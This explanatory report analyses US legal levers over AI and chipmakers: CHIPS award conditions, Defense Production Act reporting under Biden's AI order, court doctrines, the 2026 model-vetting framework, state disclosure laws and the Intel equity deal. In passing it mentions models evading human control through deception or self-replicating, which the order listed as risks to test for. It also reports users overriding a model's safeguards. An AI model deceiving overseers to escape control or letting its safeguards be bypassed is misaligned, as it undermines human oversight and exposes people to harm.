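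The statutory case for using CHIPS awards to set conditions on how chip buyers train AI models is weak. Commerce could cite its power to set the amount of each award and the requirements that every project serve national security and that applicants identify their customers. But Congress created the programme to encourage investment in chip factories, and Commerce can learn little about how customers will train AI models from knowing who they are. When Congress wanted to restrict recipients' dealings with other companies, it wrote detailed guardrails about China.

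The childcare condition is a weak precedent for safety terms because the statute expressly requires commitments to workers. Intel's customer milestones are also a weak precedent, because they required Intel to find customers so that its factories would survive, whereas safety terms might drive customers away.

Commerce has somewhat more freedom with loans. The statute allows a loan or guarantee to include "any other terms and conditions" the Secretary considers appropriate, but has no equally broad provision for grants. Courts would probably still read those words in light of the programme's purpose. If Commerce tried to regulate the AI industry through a few chip factories, courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims vast power.

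Commerce would also have to explain its choice. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, a court can set aside arbitrary actions. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required agencies to consider the relevant evidence and connect it rationally to their decisions. Commerce would need to say why customers of subsidised chipmakers should face duties that other chip buyers do not, and how a factory owner could monitor those customers' models. Congress exempted Commerce's work on the expansion guardrail from this kind of review, but not new conditions on AI.

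A customer or chipmaker might also invoke the rule against unconstitutional conditions, which limits when the government can require people to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit. The leading recent case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had funded groups that fought HIV and AIDS abroad, but required them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement 6–2. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished between conditions that define what a programme will pay for, which are generally allowed, and conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme.

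AOSI would not protect a chipmaker from every funding condition. A requirement to keep chips secure regulates conduct rather than speech, and a term limited to chips from the subsidised factory would be more closely tied to the programme than one covering the company's worldwide sales. A duty to report test results raises a more serious speech question, though courts often allow the government to require factual disclosures from businesses. The clearest violation would be a term that required customers to endorse the administration's views on AI risk or to stop their models from expressing particular political opinions.

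The AI developers would receive none of the money, so they would also have a complaint that the groups in AOSI did not. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials cannot coerce private companies into punishing someone else's speech. A developer could rely on that case if Commerce used a chipmaker to punish the developer for what its models said, but probably not if the terms dealt only with theft or dangerous tests.

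Even if a condition were lawful, a chipmaker would have to agree to it. TSMC and Micron have raised their planned investments so much that their awards cover less than 4 percent of the total. TSMC sells more than $100 billion of chips a year, so losing 1 percent of its sales would cost it more revenue in a year than a $1 billion award would provide. It might be able to impose safety terms on its customers while chips are scarce, because they have few alternatives. Intel is in a weaker position. It warned in July 2025 that it might cancel its Ohio factory if it could not find more customers, and safety terms that its rivals did not impose would make customers harder to find.

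The terms would also have to pass through several companies. TSMC might sell to Nvidia, which sells chips or servers to a cloud company, which rents computing power to an AI developer. Each company would have to impose the terms on the next, and TSMC would have no direct contract with the developer whose model it was supposed to police.

Commerce has little money left to bargain with. By mid-July 2026 it had awarded about 89 percent of the funds available for factory incentives, according to GAO. To add safety terms to agreements it has already signed, it would have to offer those companies something in return.

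## Reporting by AI developers under the Defense Production Act, 2023 to 2026

While Commerce was negotiating chip subsidies, it also used the DPA to question AI developers, who received nothing in return. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but Section 4.2 required private companies to tell the government about their most powerful models.

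### What companies had to report

The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) gave Commerce 90 days to impose the requirements. Any company developing a "potential dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one, had to report "on an ongoing basis" on three subjects:

- its current and planned training, including how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers
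- who owned and possessed the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run), and how the company protected them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response

The order told NIST to write guidance on these tests. Until NIST did so, an interim rule required companies to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) describes the order as requiring AI companies to test their models. The interim rule was narrower, since a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. The permanent rule was more ambiguous, because it covered "relevant" testing based on NIST's guidance. By the time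 the order ended, NIST had published only drafts of its main guidance on misuse.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The requirement covered cloud companies that rented out chips but had no models of their own.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters. The model also had to perform very well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block these uses.

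### How high the thresholds were

That definition depends on what a model can do, so a company cannot apply it before training. The order therefore set initial thresholds based on computing power and let Commerce revise them. They covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They also covered any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast enough networking and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second.

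Chips never run at their theoretical maximum during training. If a cluster of exactly that size achieved 40 percent of it, the time needed to reach the general threshold would be:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The two thresholds are fairly consistent with each other, since a cluster just large enough to report could train a reportable model in about a month. Such a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the leading AI chip in 2023. A company with 25,000 H100s would not have to report its cluster but could still train a reportable model in about four months.

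Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with one trillion parameters would reach the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thought the threshold was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use". The threshold was meant to cover the next generation of models.

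The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, and the same cluster would reach it in about 42 minutes. Specialised models need far less computing power, and some might help to design dangerous viruses or toxins. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, soon exceeded this threshold, taking about 10²⁴ operations to train.

Computing power is an imperfect guide to danger. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model nearly as capable as the best American models of the time, after training it with about a thirtieth of the computing power set as the general reporting threshold. An American company that trained a similar model as efficiently would have had nothing to report under that threshold.

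### The first reports

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the models in question. The order had not cited a particular section of the DPA. The Institute for Law & AI inferred from the order's wording and Commerce's statements that the basis was section 705, and BIS later confirmed this.

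Little else is known about the reports. BIS has said that it collected information, but it has not published the questions, the answers or a list of the companies. Section 705 generally requires BIS to keep individual answers confidential, though it could have published a summary, as it did for legacy chips. In September 2024 it estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds. The range is oddly vague for an agency that had just surveyed the industry, and BIS may have been trying not to reveal which companies had reported or what they had said.

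The first reports probably contained more information about security, computing clusters and future plans than about dangerous abilities, because almost no finished model had passed 10²⁶ training operations. There is no public evidence that any of these reports changed a government decision.

Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. That part relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law about foreign threats, rather than the DPA.

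### The proposed rule

A single survey did not satisfy the order's demand for continuing reports. On 11 September 2024 BIS published a proposed rule that would have added a permanent reporting system for AI to its survey regulations. It also changed several of the thresholds:

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General models | More than 10²⁶ operations to train the model | More than 10²⁶ operations in a training run |
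| Biological models | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's theoretical speed | 10²⁰ operations a second | More than 10²⁰, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster's network speed | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
| Cluster's location | A single data centre | No such limit |

Sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero. Manufacturers often advertise speeds that assume it, which can double the figure, so BIS's wording would have made clear which figure to use. Without the single-site limit, the reporting requirement would have covered a cluster spread across several connected buildings.

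The order applied its threshold to a model, while the rule applied its threshold to a training run, and this change could have created a loophole. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for initial training and 4 × 10²⁵ for later refinement, the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would exceed the order's threshold, but the developer might argue that these were two runs, each below the rule's threshold. BIS defined training to include both stages but did not say whether to add their operations together.

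Companies would have notified BIS by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, listing any covered activity in the past quarter or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions. The company would have had 30 days to respond, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an answer. After its last covered activity, a company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

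This timetable would usually have given the government some warning. A developer planning to start a run in June would have had to report it by 15 April. But a developer that decided on 20 April to begin a 29-day run on 1 May could have finished it before its next notification was due in July. The rule did not require developers to wait for BIS to respond, and BIS could not have stopped the run.

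BIS would have asked about the order's three subjects and a fourth, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models or to national security risks. The preamble attributes all four to the order, although the order lists only the first three. The fourth would have let BIS ask about risks that nobody had foreseen in 2023, but it was also the most open to the complaint that BIS was regulating AI in general.

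BIS estimated that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if divided among 15 companies. An ordinary industry survey takes 8 to 14 hours. The work would be noticeable for a small laboratory, but its cost would be trivial compared with that of training a model with 10²⁶ operations.

### Revocation

Public comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal Biden's order. He did so on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, with Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

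BIS never put the proposed rule into effect. The reporting requirement thus lapsed at about the time it would have begun to produce test results for models above the general threshold. By outside estimates, xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was among the first models to exceed 10²⁶ operations.

BIS kept its authority to conduct surveys after the revocation because that authority comes from Executive Order 13603, which Trump left in force. Commerce could send AI developers another questionnaire without a new order from the President, provided it met the usual conditions for a survey.

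### Whether section 705 allows this

No developer challenged the requirement in court before Trump revoked it, so the legal dispute took place in policy papers and public comments. Supporters cited section 705's broad wording, the 2003 amendment on industry studies, and decades of surveys, some with questions about cybersecurity. Mondaq's *US Government Proposes Reporting Requirements* quotes a statement in which Commerce presented the AI rule as building on BIS's "long history" of such work.

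BIS tried to connect each question to defense. It pointed out that manufacturers were already putting AI into aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software. BIS argued that the government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build the most capable models, and whether it should encourage more of them. The government needed test results because an unreliable model in a weapon could cause a fatal accident, and security information because an enemy might sabotage a model the military relied on. It also needed to know what dangerous things an adversary could do with the models.

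Critics objected that Biden was using a production statute to regulate a civilian technology. The Institute for Law & AI finds two common versions of this objection "legally dubious". One is that the Act concerns production and not restriction, but a duty to report does not restrict production. The other is that AI is not a national emergency, but section 705 does not require one. The institute is more troubled that the reporting would continue indefinitely.

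Mehra makes a more careful case against the order. Past Presidents mostly used the DPA to relieve shortages of tangible goods, but AI was not scarce, and the industry had taken in more than $214 billion in the year after Biden's order. Mehra also thinks the order's questions were better suited to planning future regulation than to producing or protecting anything the military needed. In Mehra's view, a lawful order would need a concrete link to defense, a specific threat, and measures that addressed a tangible defense need.

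Mehra faults the order for relying on vague worries about bias, fraud and lost jobs, but the quoted phrases come from its general statements of purpose. Section 4.2 itself refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and three of its four test topics (biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication) are fairly obviously related to security. The fourth, influencing "real or virtual events", is vaguer. An industry study also does not need to begin with a shortage, since one of its purposes is to find out whether a shortage exists.

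The objection about future regulation is stronger. BIS wanted the same information every quarter for as long as a company kept training large models, and it reserved the right to ask about almost any risk. At some point that looks more like supervising an industry than studying it. A court could probably accept a repeated survey about defense-related abilities and security but reject questions such as whether a chatbot treats job applicants fairly.

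One of Mehra's examples of a lawful mandate goes further than Biden did. Mehra would let a President require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks on defense networks or critical infrastructure. The connection to defense is clear, but section 705 covers obtaining information. A duty to change how a model is trained would need some other basis, such as a contract.

### Major questions and the end of Chevron

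Mehra also thinks the major questions doctrine could have applied to the order. In the leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a seldom-used part of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal. The Supreme Court rejected the plan because Congress had not clearly authorised it. The Court considered how new and broad the claimed power was, and its economic and political significance.

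Mehra cites the cost of preparing reports and possible delays in releasing products. Even at $300 an hour, however, the 5,000 hours BIS estimated would cost $1.5 million a year. The student debt relief that the Court blocked under the major questions doctrine in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) involved about $430 billion. AI policy is politically significant, and Mehra notes that legislators in 45 states introduced 694 AI bills in 2024. But requiring at most 15 companies to answer a confidential questionnaire settles very little of that debate. The doctrine would be a much greater obstacle to a rule that required companies to get permission before training or releasing a model.

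The law changed again in June 2024, when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under *Chevron*, courts had deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's views persuasive.

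BIS could therefore no longer expect a court to accept its reading of "industry studies" or "administration" of the DPA merely because the reading was reasonable. But the Supreme Court also recognised in *Loper Bright* that Congress sometimes gives officials discretion, and mentioned "appropriate" as a word that can do so. Section 705 uses both that word and "in his discretion". A court would probably decide the limits of that discretion independently, then give the government considerable freedom within them.

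### The tariff ruling

The Supreme Court interpreted another broadly worded economic statute, IEEPA, in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on 20 February 2026. IEEPA lets the President "regulate" imports during a declared emergency, and Trump had used it to impose tariffs on most of the world. The Court held 6–3 that the power to regulate imports did not include a power to impose tariffs.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts relied on it, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary tools for interpreting statutes were enough to decide the case. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented, and Kavanaugh argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

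No majority therefore held that the doctrine limits a President's use of emergency powers. But all six justices refused to read a major power into a general verb. Their reasoning weakens any argument that the power to "allocate" facilities in Title I of the DPA authorizes a licensing system for AI. It threatens a reporting requirement much less, because section 705 explicitly mentions reports, while IEEPA does not mention tariffs.

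The case also affects Mehra's advice to Trump. Mehra suggested in January 2025 that courts would defer more to a new AI order that focused on foreign threats, because the President has his own constitutional powers in foreign affairs. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett were unwilling to make such an exception for tariffs, but tariffs are a tax, and the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress. An order asking American developers how they protect their models from Chinese spies would raise a different question, which the ruling did not decide.

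### Compelled speech

A developer could also object that a reporting duty violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. But governments rely on compulsory reports to collect taxes and inspect food, and courts generally allow agencies to require factual reports. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld a rule requiring investment managers to disclose their holdings confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

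Governments have a harder time requiring companies to state opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), another federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and plan to reduce the risk. The state would have kept the assessments confidential, but the court thought the state was still making companies give their views on a controversial subject and act as its censors. In September 2024, the same court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation.

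The size of a cluster and the number of people with access to a model's weights are facts. So is a test result, such as a model completing 12 of 20 hacking tasks, although people may disagree about what it means. Asking whether the model is a danger to society is closer to asking for an opinion. BIS could reduce the legal risk by asking for measurements, methods and descriptions of safeguards, and having its own analysts draw conclusions. The California cases also involved other people's lawful speech, which weapons tests mostly do not.

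Requiring publication would need a separate justification. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can often require a business to give consumers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. Lower courts disagree about how far this rule extends beyond advertising and labels. Publishing a full account of how a model helped a tester design a weapon would be dangerous, so a confidential report may be safer as well as easier to defend legally.

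### The vetting debate of 2026

The Trump administration returned to the subject after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. In early May, the press reported that the White House was considering a review system that would give the government first access to such models. This would have gone well beyond Biden's order, which required companies to describe their models but not to hand them over for testing.

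Ball, a former Trump White House adviser, and Frazier, a law professor, argued that the President had no clear authority to require this. They called Title VII a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the Act, and thought compelled disclosure of a model did not fit neatly into any of the Act's powers. They also thought courts would probably reject the readings of IEEPA and the Communications Act of 1934 needed to authorize it.

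A mandatory system would need legal authority to access a model, test it, and delay its release if it failed. Section 705 permits inspection of a company's "property", so the government could argue that it covers access and perhaps testing, but nothing in the section supports delaying a release. If courts regarded publishing a model as speech, a rule requiring official approval before release could also be a prior restraint, a restriction on speech that courts view with particular suspicion.

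Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks before release, run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST. If CAISI found a serious threat, it would alert the government's cybersecurity agency, which could help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. They thought developers would agree because no company would want to have skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks.

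Voluntary testing was expanding. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

An early outline of a presidential order called for companies to give the government 90 days of access to their models before public release. Defense One (2026) reported that the administration dropped that version after the industry complained of overregulation. Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directed agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Director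 of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities.

The order names no statute as the legal authority for the framework. Just Security, a legal affairs site, pointed out that a mandatory system would have needed a basis in existing law or a new law, and expected courts to quickly block a system that had neither. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises agencies to require licences, which is weaker than the ban some reports described. Another clause preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws.

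Before releasing its new model, Fable 5, Anthropic gave the government a preview and worked with officials to reduce the risks. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, following reports that users could override Fable's safeguards. HSF Kramer, a law firm, reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with an order to keep foreign nationals from using Fable. Because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, it disabled the affected models for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations first.

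These events led critics with different politics to the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the system a "de facto involuntary" approval regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, described the framework as voluntary in name only. They have a point, because a company that can lose its worldwide market at 90 minutes' notice is not entirely free to decline a request. But the pressure comes from export controls, which are a separate body of law from the DPA.

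The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. The tests and the threshold for coverage are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but still secret, according to The Next Web. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that agreed to the arrangement at a White House meeting. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still could not see the framework and that it was unclear which models it covered.

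Biden's system legally required developers to report above a public threshold, and anyone could read and comment on the proposed rule, but the government received only paperwork. Under Trump's framework, government testers can use the model itself, so they should learn more about its abilities. However, the tests in Trump's order cover hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control, and the framework does not legally require developers to report planned training runs.

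### State disclosure laws

States have imposed some of the duties that ended with Biden's order. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but expressly counts later refinement of the model, which avoids the loophole in the proposed federal rule. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

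New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws make much more information public than section 705 surveys. But they do not give the federal government a confidential list of planned training runs and computing clusters, which was perhaps the part of Biden's order most useful for national security.

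Trump has tried to replace such state laws with a single federal standard. In a 2025 order, he told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025). An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, and the commission can do so only within the authority Congress has given it. Its main statute, the Communications Act, was written for telephones and broadcasting, so a federal standard based on it would face many of the same objections as Biden's use of the DPA.

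## Chip grants turned into government shareholdings, 2025 to 2026

Trump has had more success changing the CHIPS Act's contracts than changing the Act itself. In March 2025 he told Congress that the Act was a "horrible, horrible thing" and asked lawmakers to get rid of it, but they did not. At the end of that month he put the CHIPS office under a new Commerce Department body, the United States Investment Accelerator, with orders to negotiate better deals than Biden's officials had. According to *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), an Intel shareholder's lawsuit over the events that followed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signalled that he might withhold grants that companies had already won.

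### The pressure on Intel

Intel had the largest award, worth up to $7.865 billion. In December 2024 its finance chief called the agreement "ironclad." By late June 2025 Intel had received about $2.2 billion and had asked for another $850 million for work it had already done. The rest depended on future milestones.

On 7 August Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump at the White House four days later. Trump has said he suggested at the meeting that Intel give the United States 10 percent of the company. Intel announced a deal on 22 August.

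*'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) summarises what WIRED magazine found in the court papers. A Commerce lawyer, David Shapiro, warned Intel's finance chief not to think this was a negotiation. Shapiro accepted that the board could say no, but said that "rejection will have consequences" he could not predict. According to the board's minutes, the directors found the proposed terms unattractive. They approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers argue that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

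### What the government received

The government put in no new money. It paid for the shares with two awards that Intel had already won, the factory grant and the Secure Enclave award for military chips. Intel set out the terms in a filing for investors:

| Term | Detail |
| --- | --- |
| Rest of the factory grant | $5.695 billion, for 274.6 million shares ($20.74 each) |
| Secure Enclave money | $3.175 billion, for 158.7 million shares in escrow ($20 each) |
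| Warrant | A right to buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 within five years, but only if Intel's share of its factory business falls below 51 percent |
| Voting | Commerce must vote as Intel's board recommends, except on matters that threaten the agreement or Intel's relationship with the government |
| Resale | None for a year, then only through offerings to a broad group of investors |

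Commerce was to get a total of 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9 percent of the company. The average price was $20.47 a share, according to Intel's joint announcement with the administration. The shares held in escrow pass to Commerce as Intel receives the Secure Enclave money.

Intel gained something from the deal, because it got the cash at once and no longer risked missing a deadline. Apart from the $850 million, most of the remaining factory grant had still depended on milestones, and Intel had announced in July that it was slowing construction in Ohio. Trump therefore overstated his case when he boasted that the United States had paid nothing for shares worth about $11 billion. Paisner also overstates in arguing that Intel got nothing meaningful in return because the government had already promised the money. But the benefit may not have been worth a tenth of the company, since at Trump's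 valuation Intel gave up shares worth about $2 billion more than all the cash it was due to receive.

The escrow terms also create an odd incentive. If Intel has not received all its Secure Enclave money when the programme ends, for whatever reason, Commerce gets half of the remaining escrowed shares for free and Intel cancels the rest. Suppose the government paid none of the money. At a share price of P dollars, its gains in millions of dollars would be:

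- if it paid in full: 158.74 × P − 3,174.8
- if it paid nothing: 79.37 × P

The government would make the same amount by paying or not paying if Intel's shares were worth $40 each. They were worth about $25 when Intel signed, so the government would have made more money by not paying, leaving aside the value of the chips themselves. At the much higher share prices of mid-2026, it would do better to pay.

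### The conditions Commerce gave up

Five days after announcing the deal, Intel and Commerce amended the grant agreement. Intel reported that the amendment removed the milestones, the profit-sharing terms, workforce policies that the law did not require, and most other restrictions. The amendment kept the guardrails on expansion and joint research abroad, the ban on spending the award on dividends or buybacks, and a restriction on selling control of the company to foreign entities of concern. Commerce can still demand repayment if Intel breaks these terms.

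Intel is no longer bound by its promise to spend at least $35 billion on research in the United States. The warrant partly replaces the old limits on selling the factory business, because a sale would let the government buy more shares cheaply.

Under the amended agreement, a project counts as complete once Intel has spent as much on eligible costs as the full award. Intel had already spent that much, so Commerce considered all six projects complete on the day it signed, although the Ohio factory was years from opening. GAO reports that Commerce no longer requires Intel to report progress on the old milestones.

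### Later shareholdings

Other chipmakers were in a stronger position. An official said in August 2025 that the administration would not seek shares from companies that were increasing their American investments, such as TSMC and Micron, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Won’t Seek Equity From Chipmakers With US Investment Plans* (2025). Some recipients were reportedly ready to give up their grants rather than hand over shares (Electronics360's *Chipmakers balk at government equity for CHIPS Act funding* (2025)). Commerce has since asked mostly smaller companies for equity, and it now does so before making an award. GAO and Nazzaro (2026), in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*, describe these deals:

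| Recipient | Project | Federal support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| USA Rare Earth | Mining, metals and magnets | $277 million grant, $1.3 billion loan |
| Crucible Metals | Metal refinery | $210 million |
| Vulcan Elements | Magnets | $50 million |
| xLight | New light source for printing chips | $150 million |
| SandboxAQ | AI to find new chipmaking materials | $500 million |
| I-Pulse | Chips for harsh environments | $250 million |
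| Nine preliminary awards | Quantum computing | About $2 billion |
| Seven preliminary awards | Chips and chipmaking equipment | $874 million |

The last group includes up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries, a large contract chipmaker. USA Rare Earth gave Commerce shares worth $277 million in return for its grant, and warrants worth about $302 million in return for its loan. GAO did not publish the terms for the other companies with final awards because those terms are proprietary. In October 2026 Commerce made final research awards of up to $389 million to four companies working on power semiconductors and related materials, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026).

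These have all been minority stakes, but Commerce has also sought a majority stake in Pure Lithium, a battery company, as Bolt (2026) reported in November in *The Commerce Department Asked for a 51 Percent Controlling Stake*.

Intel had received $7.865 billion, or 60 percent, of the $13.1 billion that Commerce had paid out for factories by April 2026.

### Natcast and the research money

Commerce is paying for the xLight, SandboxAQ, I-Pulse and quantum deals out of the $11 billion for research, where it freed up money by cancelling earlier awards. The largest was Natcast's $7.4 billion for running the National Semiconductor Technology Center. In August 2025, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that Commerce had broken the Government Corporation Control Act by creating Natcast. The Act requires an agency to have specific authorisation from Congress to create or acquire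 a corporation that acts as an agency. The office had earlier approved Natcast's creation, but decided that its earlier reasoning contained errors.

Natcast laid off its staff and closed in September. Commerce recovered most of what it had paid, but lost $64.1 million to closing costs such as leases. In December it also ended a $285 million award for an institute working on digital simulations of chip production. This time there was no legal defect, but officials told GAO that the institute did not match the administration's priorities.

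In all, Commerce cancelled about $7.8 billion of research awards, and it has spent only about 5 percent of the $11 billion. In September 2025 it invited new proposals, especially in AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, and warned applicants that it might ask for shares, patent licences or royalties. GAO found that Commerce had no detailed plan for meeting the statute's requirements for the technology center and had not publicly explained how the new awards fitted the research programmes Congress had created. Commerce agreed to draw up plans.

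This could matter for secure AI chips. Security measurement is still an eligible subject, but shared testing methods and open standards do not produce shares that rise in value. A programme run for a financial return will probably favour companies with a product to sell.

### Whether the CHIPS Act allows it

The Act's section on factory awards provides for grants, loans and similar support, and does not mention shares. Commerce's best argument comes from a separate section, *15 U.S.C. § 4659*, which gives it more freedom over the terms of grants. That section lets the Secretary enter into contracts, grants and "other transactions" on "such terms as the Secretary considers appropriate", and require payments as a condition of support. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise* also identifies "other transaction authority" as the apparent basis for the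 Intel deal. A government lawyer could describe the shares as one of the agreed terms or as a payment in kind.

The main difficulty is that Congress has said so explicitly when it wanted the government to take equity. The 2008 bank rescue and the 2020 pandemic relief law both provided for the Treasury to receive warrants or other securities from companies it helped. The CHIPS Act itself requires Commerce to establish an investment fund for start-ups as part of the technology center. A stake in a start-up such as xLight is therefore easier to defend than one in Intel. However, Congress wanted Commerce to set up the fund in partnership with the private sector, and by May 2026 officials had not yet brought in private partners.

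The Supreme Court's tariff ruling also suggests that judges will hesitate to read a large new power into general statutory language. But tariffs apply to every importer, whereas Intel signed a contract. If Intel signed voluntarily, a court might see the shares as part of an ordinary bargain over a subsidy. The evidence of threats therefore matters to both the question of statutory authority and the claims against Intel's directors.

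The Natcast opinion is awkward for Commerce because, according to a summary by Midpage, a legal research service, the Justice Department rejected an argument that the "other transactions" clause let Commerce create a corporation. The opinion does not settle whether Commerce could take shares in Intel, because the Government Corporation Control Act requires specific authorisation for a corporation that acts as a government agency, and Intel does not act as one. A 51 percent stake in a company that then carried out federal policy would be much closer to what the Act forbids.

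In its August 2026 audit, GAO described the shareholdings but did not decide whether the Act permits them. No court had ruled on the question by early December. Intel warned its investors that a court, Congress or the executive branch could later find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable".

### Who can sue

Taxpayers generally cannot challenge federal spending in court, and a company that has just repaired its relations with the President has little reason to sue him. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* predicted that someone would eventually sue if Trump regularly demanded shares in return for contracts or permits. It also said that selective deals might escape challenge, and that Congress would have to act if it wanted control.

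Paisner took a different route to court, a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf because its directors will not. He wants the court to cancel the government's shares. He alleges that the government lacked statutory authority and that the directors gave in to extortion and had conflicts of interest. The voting terms gave the directors the support of a 9.9 percent shareholder, and Intel's law firm, Skadden, had promised the administration $100 million of free legal work.

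Paisner sued in a Delaware state court in March 2026. Commerce moved the case to federal court in April, and in May Intel and Commerce asked Judge Richard Andrews to dismiss it, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). Andrews is due to hear the case on 10 December. He may never rule on what the CHIPS Act means, because a shareholder must normally ask the board to sue before doing so himself, and Paisner did not. Paisner argued that directors who had approved the deal would never challenge it.

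### A return for taxpayers

*US Seeks Intel Stake Without Governance Rights, Lutnick Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that Lutnick defended the Intel plan by criticising Biden's grants for giving taxpayers nothing back. CTech, an Israeli business news site, reports that he has also said Tan did not want the grant money, though neither man explained why.

The financial results have favoured Lutnick. GAO valued the stake at $44.6 billion in July 2026, when Intel's shares traded at about $103. Profit sharing, capped at 75 percent of the award, could have returned at most about $5.9 billion. But in November shareholders sued Intel after its stock fell 29 percent, accusing it of hiding the effects of a slump in personal computers (Claims Journal's *Intel Sued By Shareholders Following 29% Stock Plunge* (2026)). A fall of that size from GAO's valuation would mean a paper loss of about $13 billion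 for the government, which would still be far better off than under the original grant.

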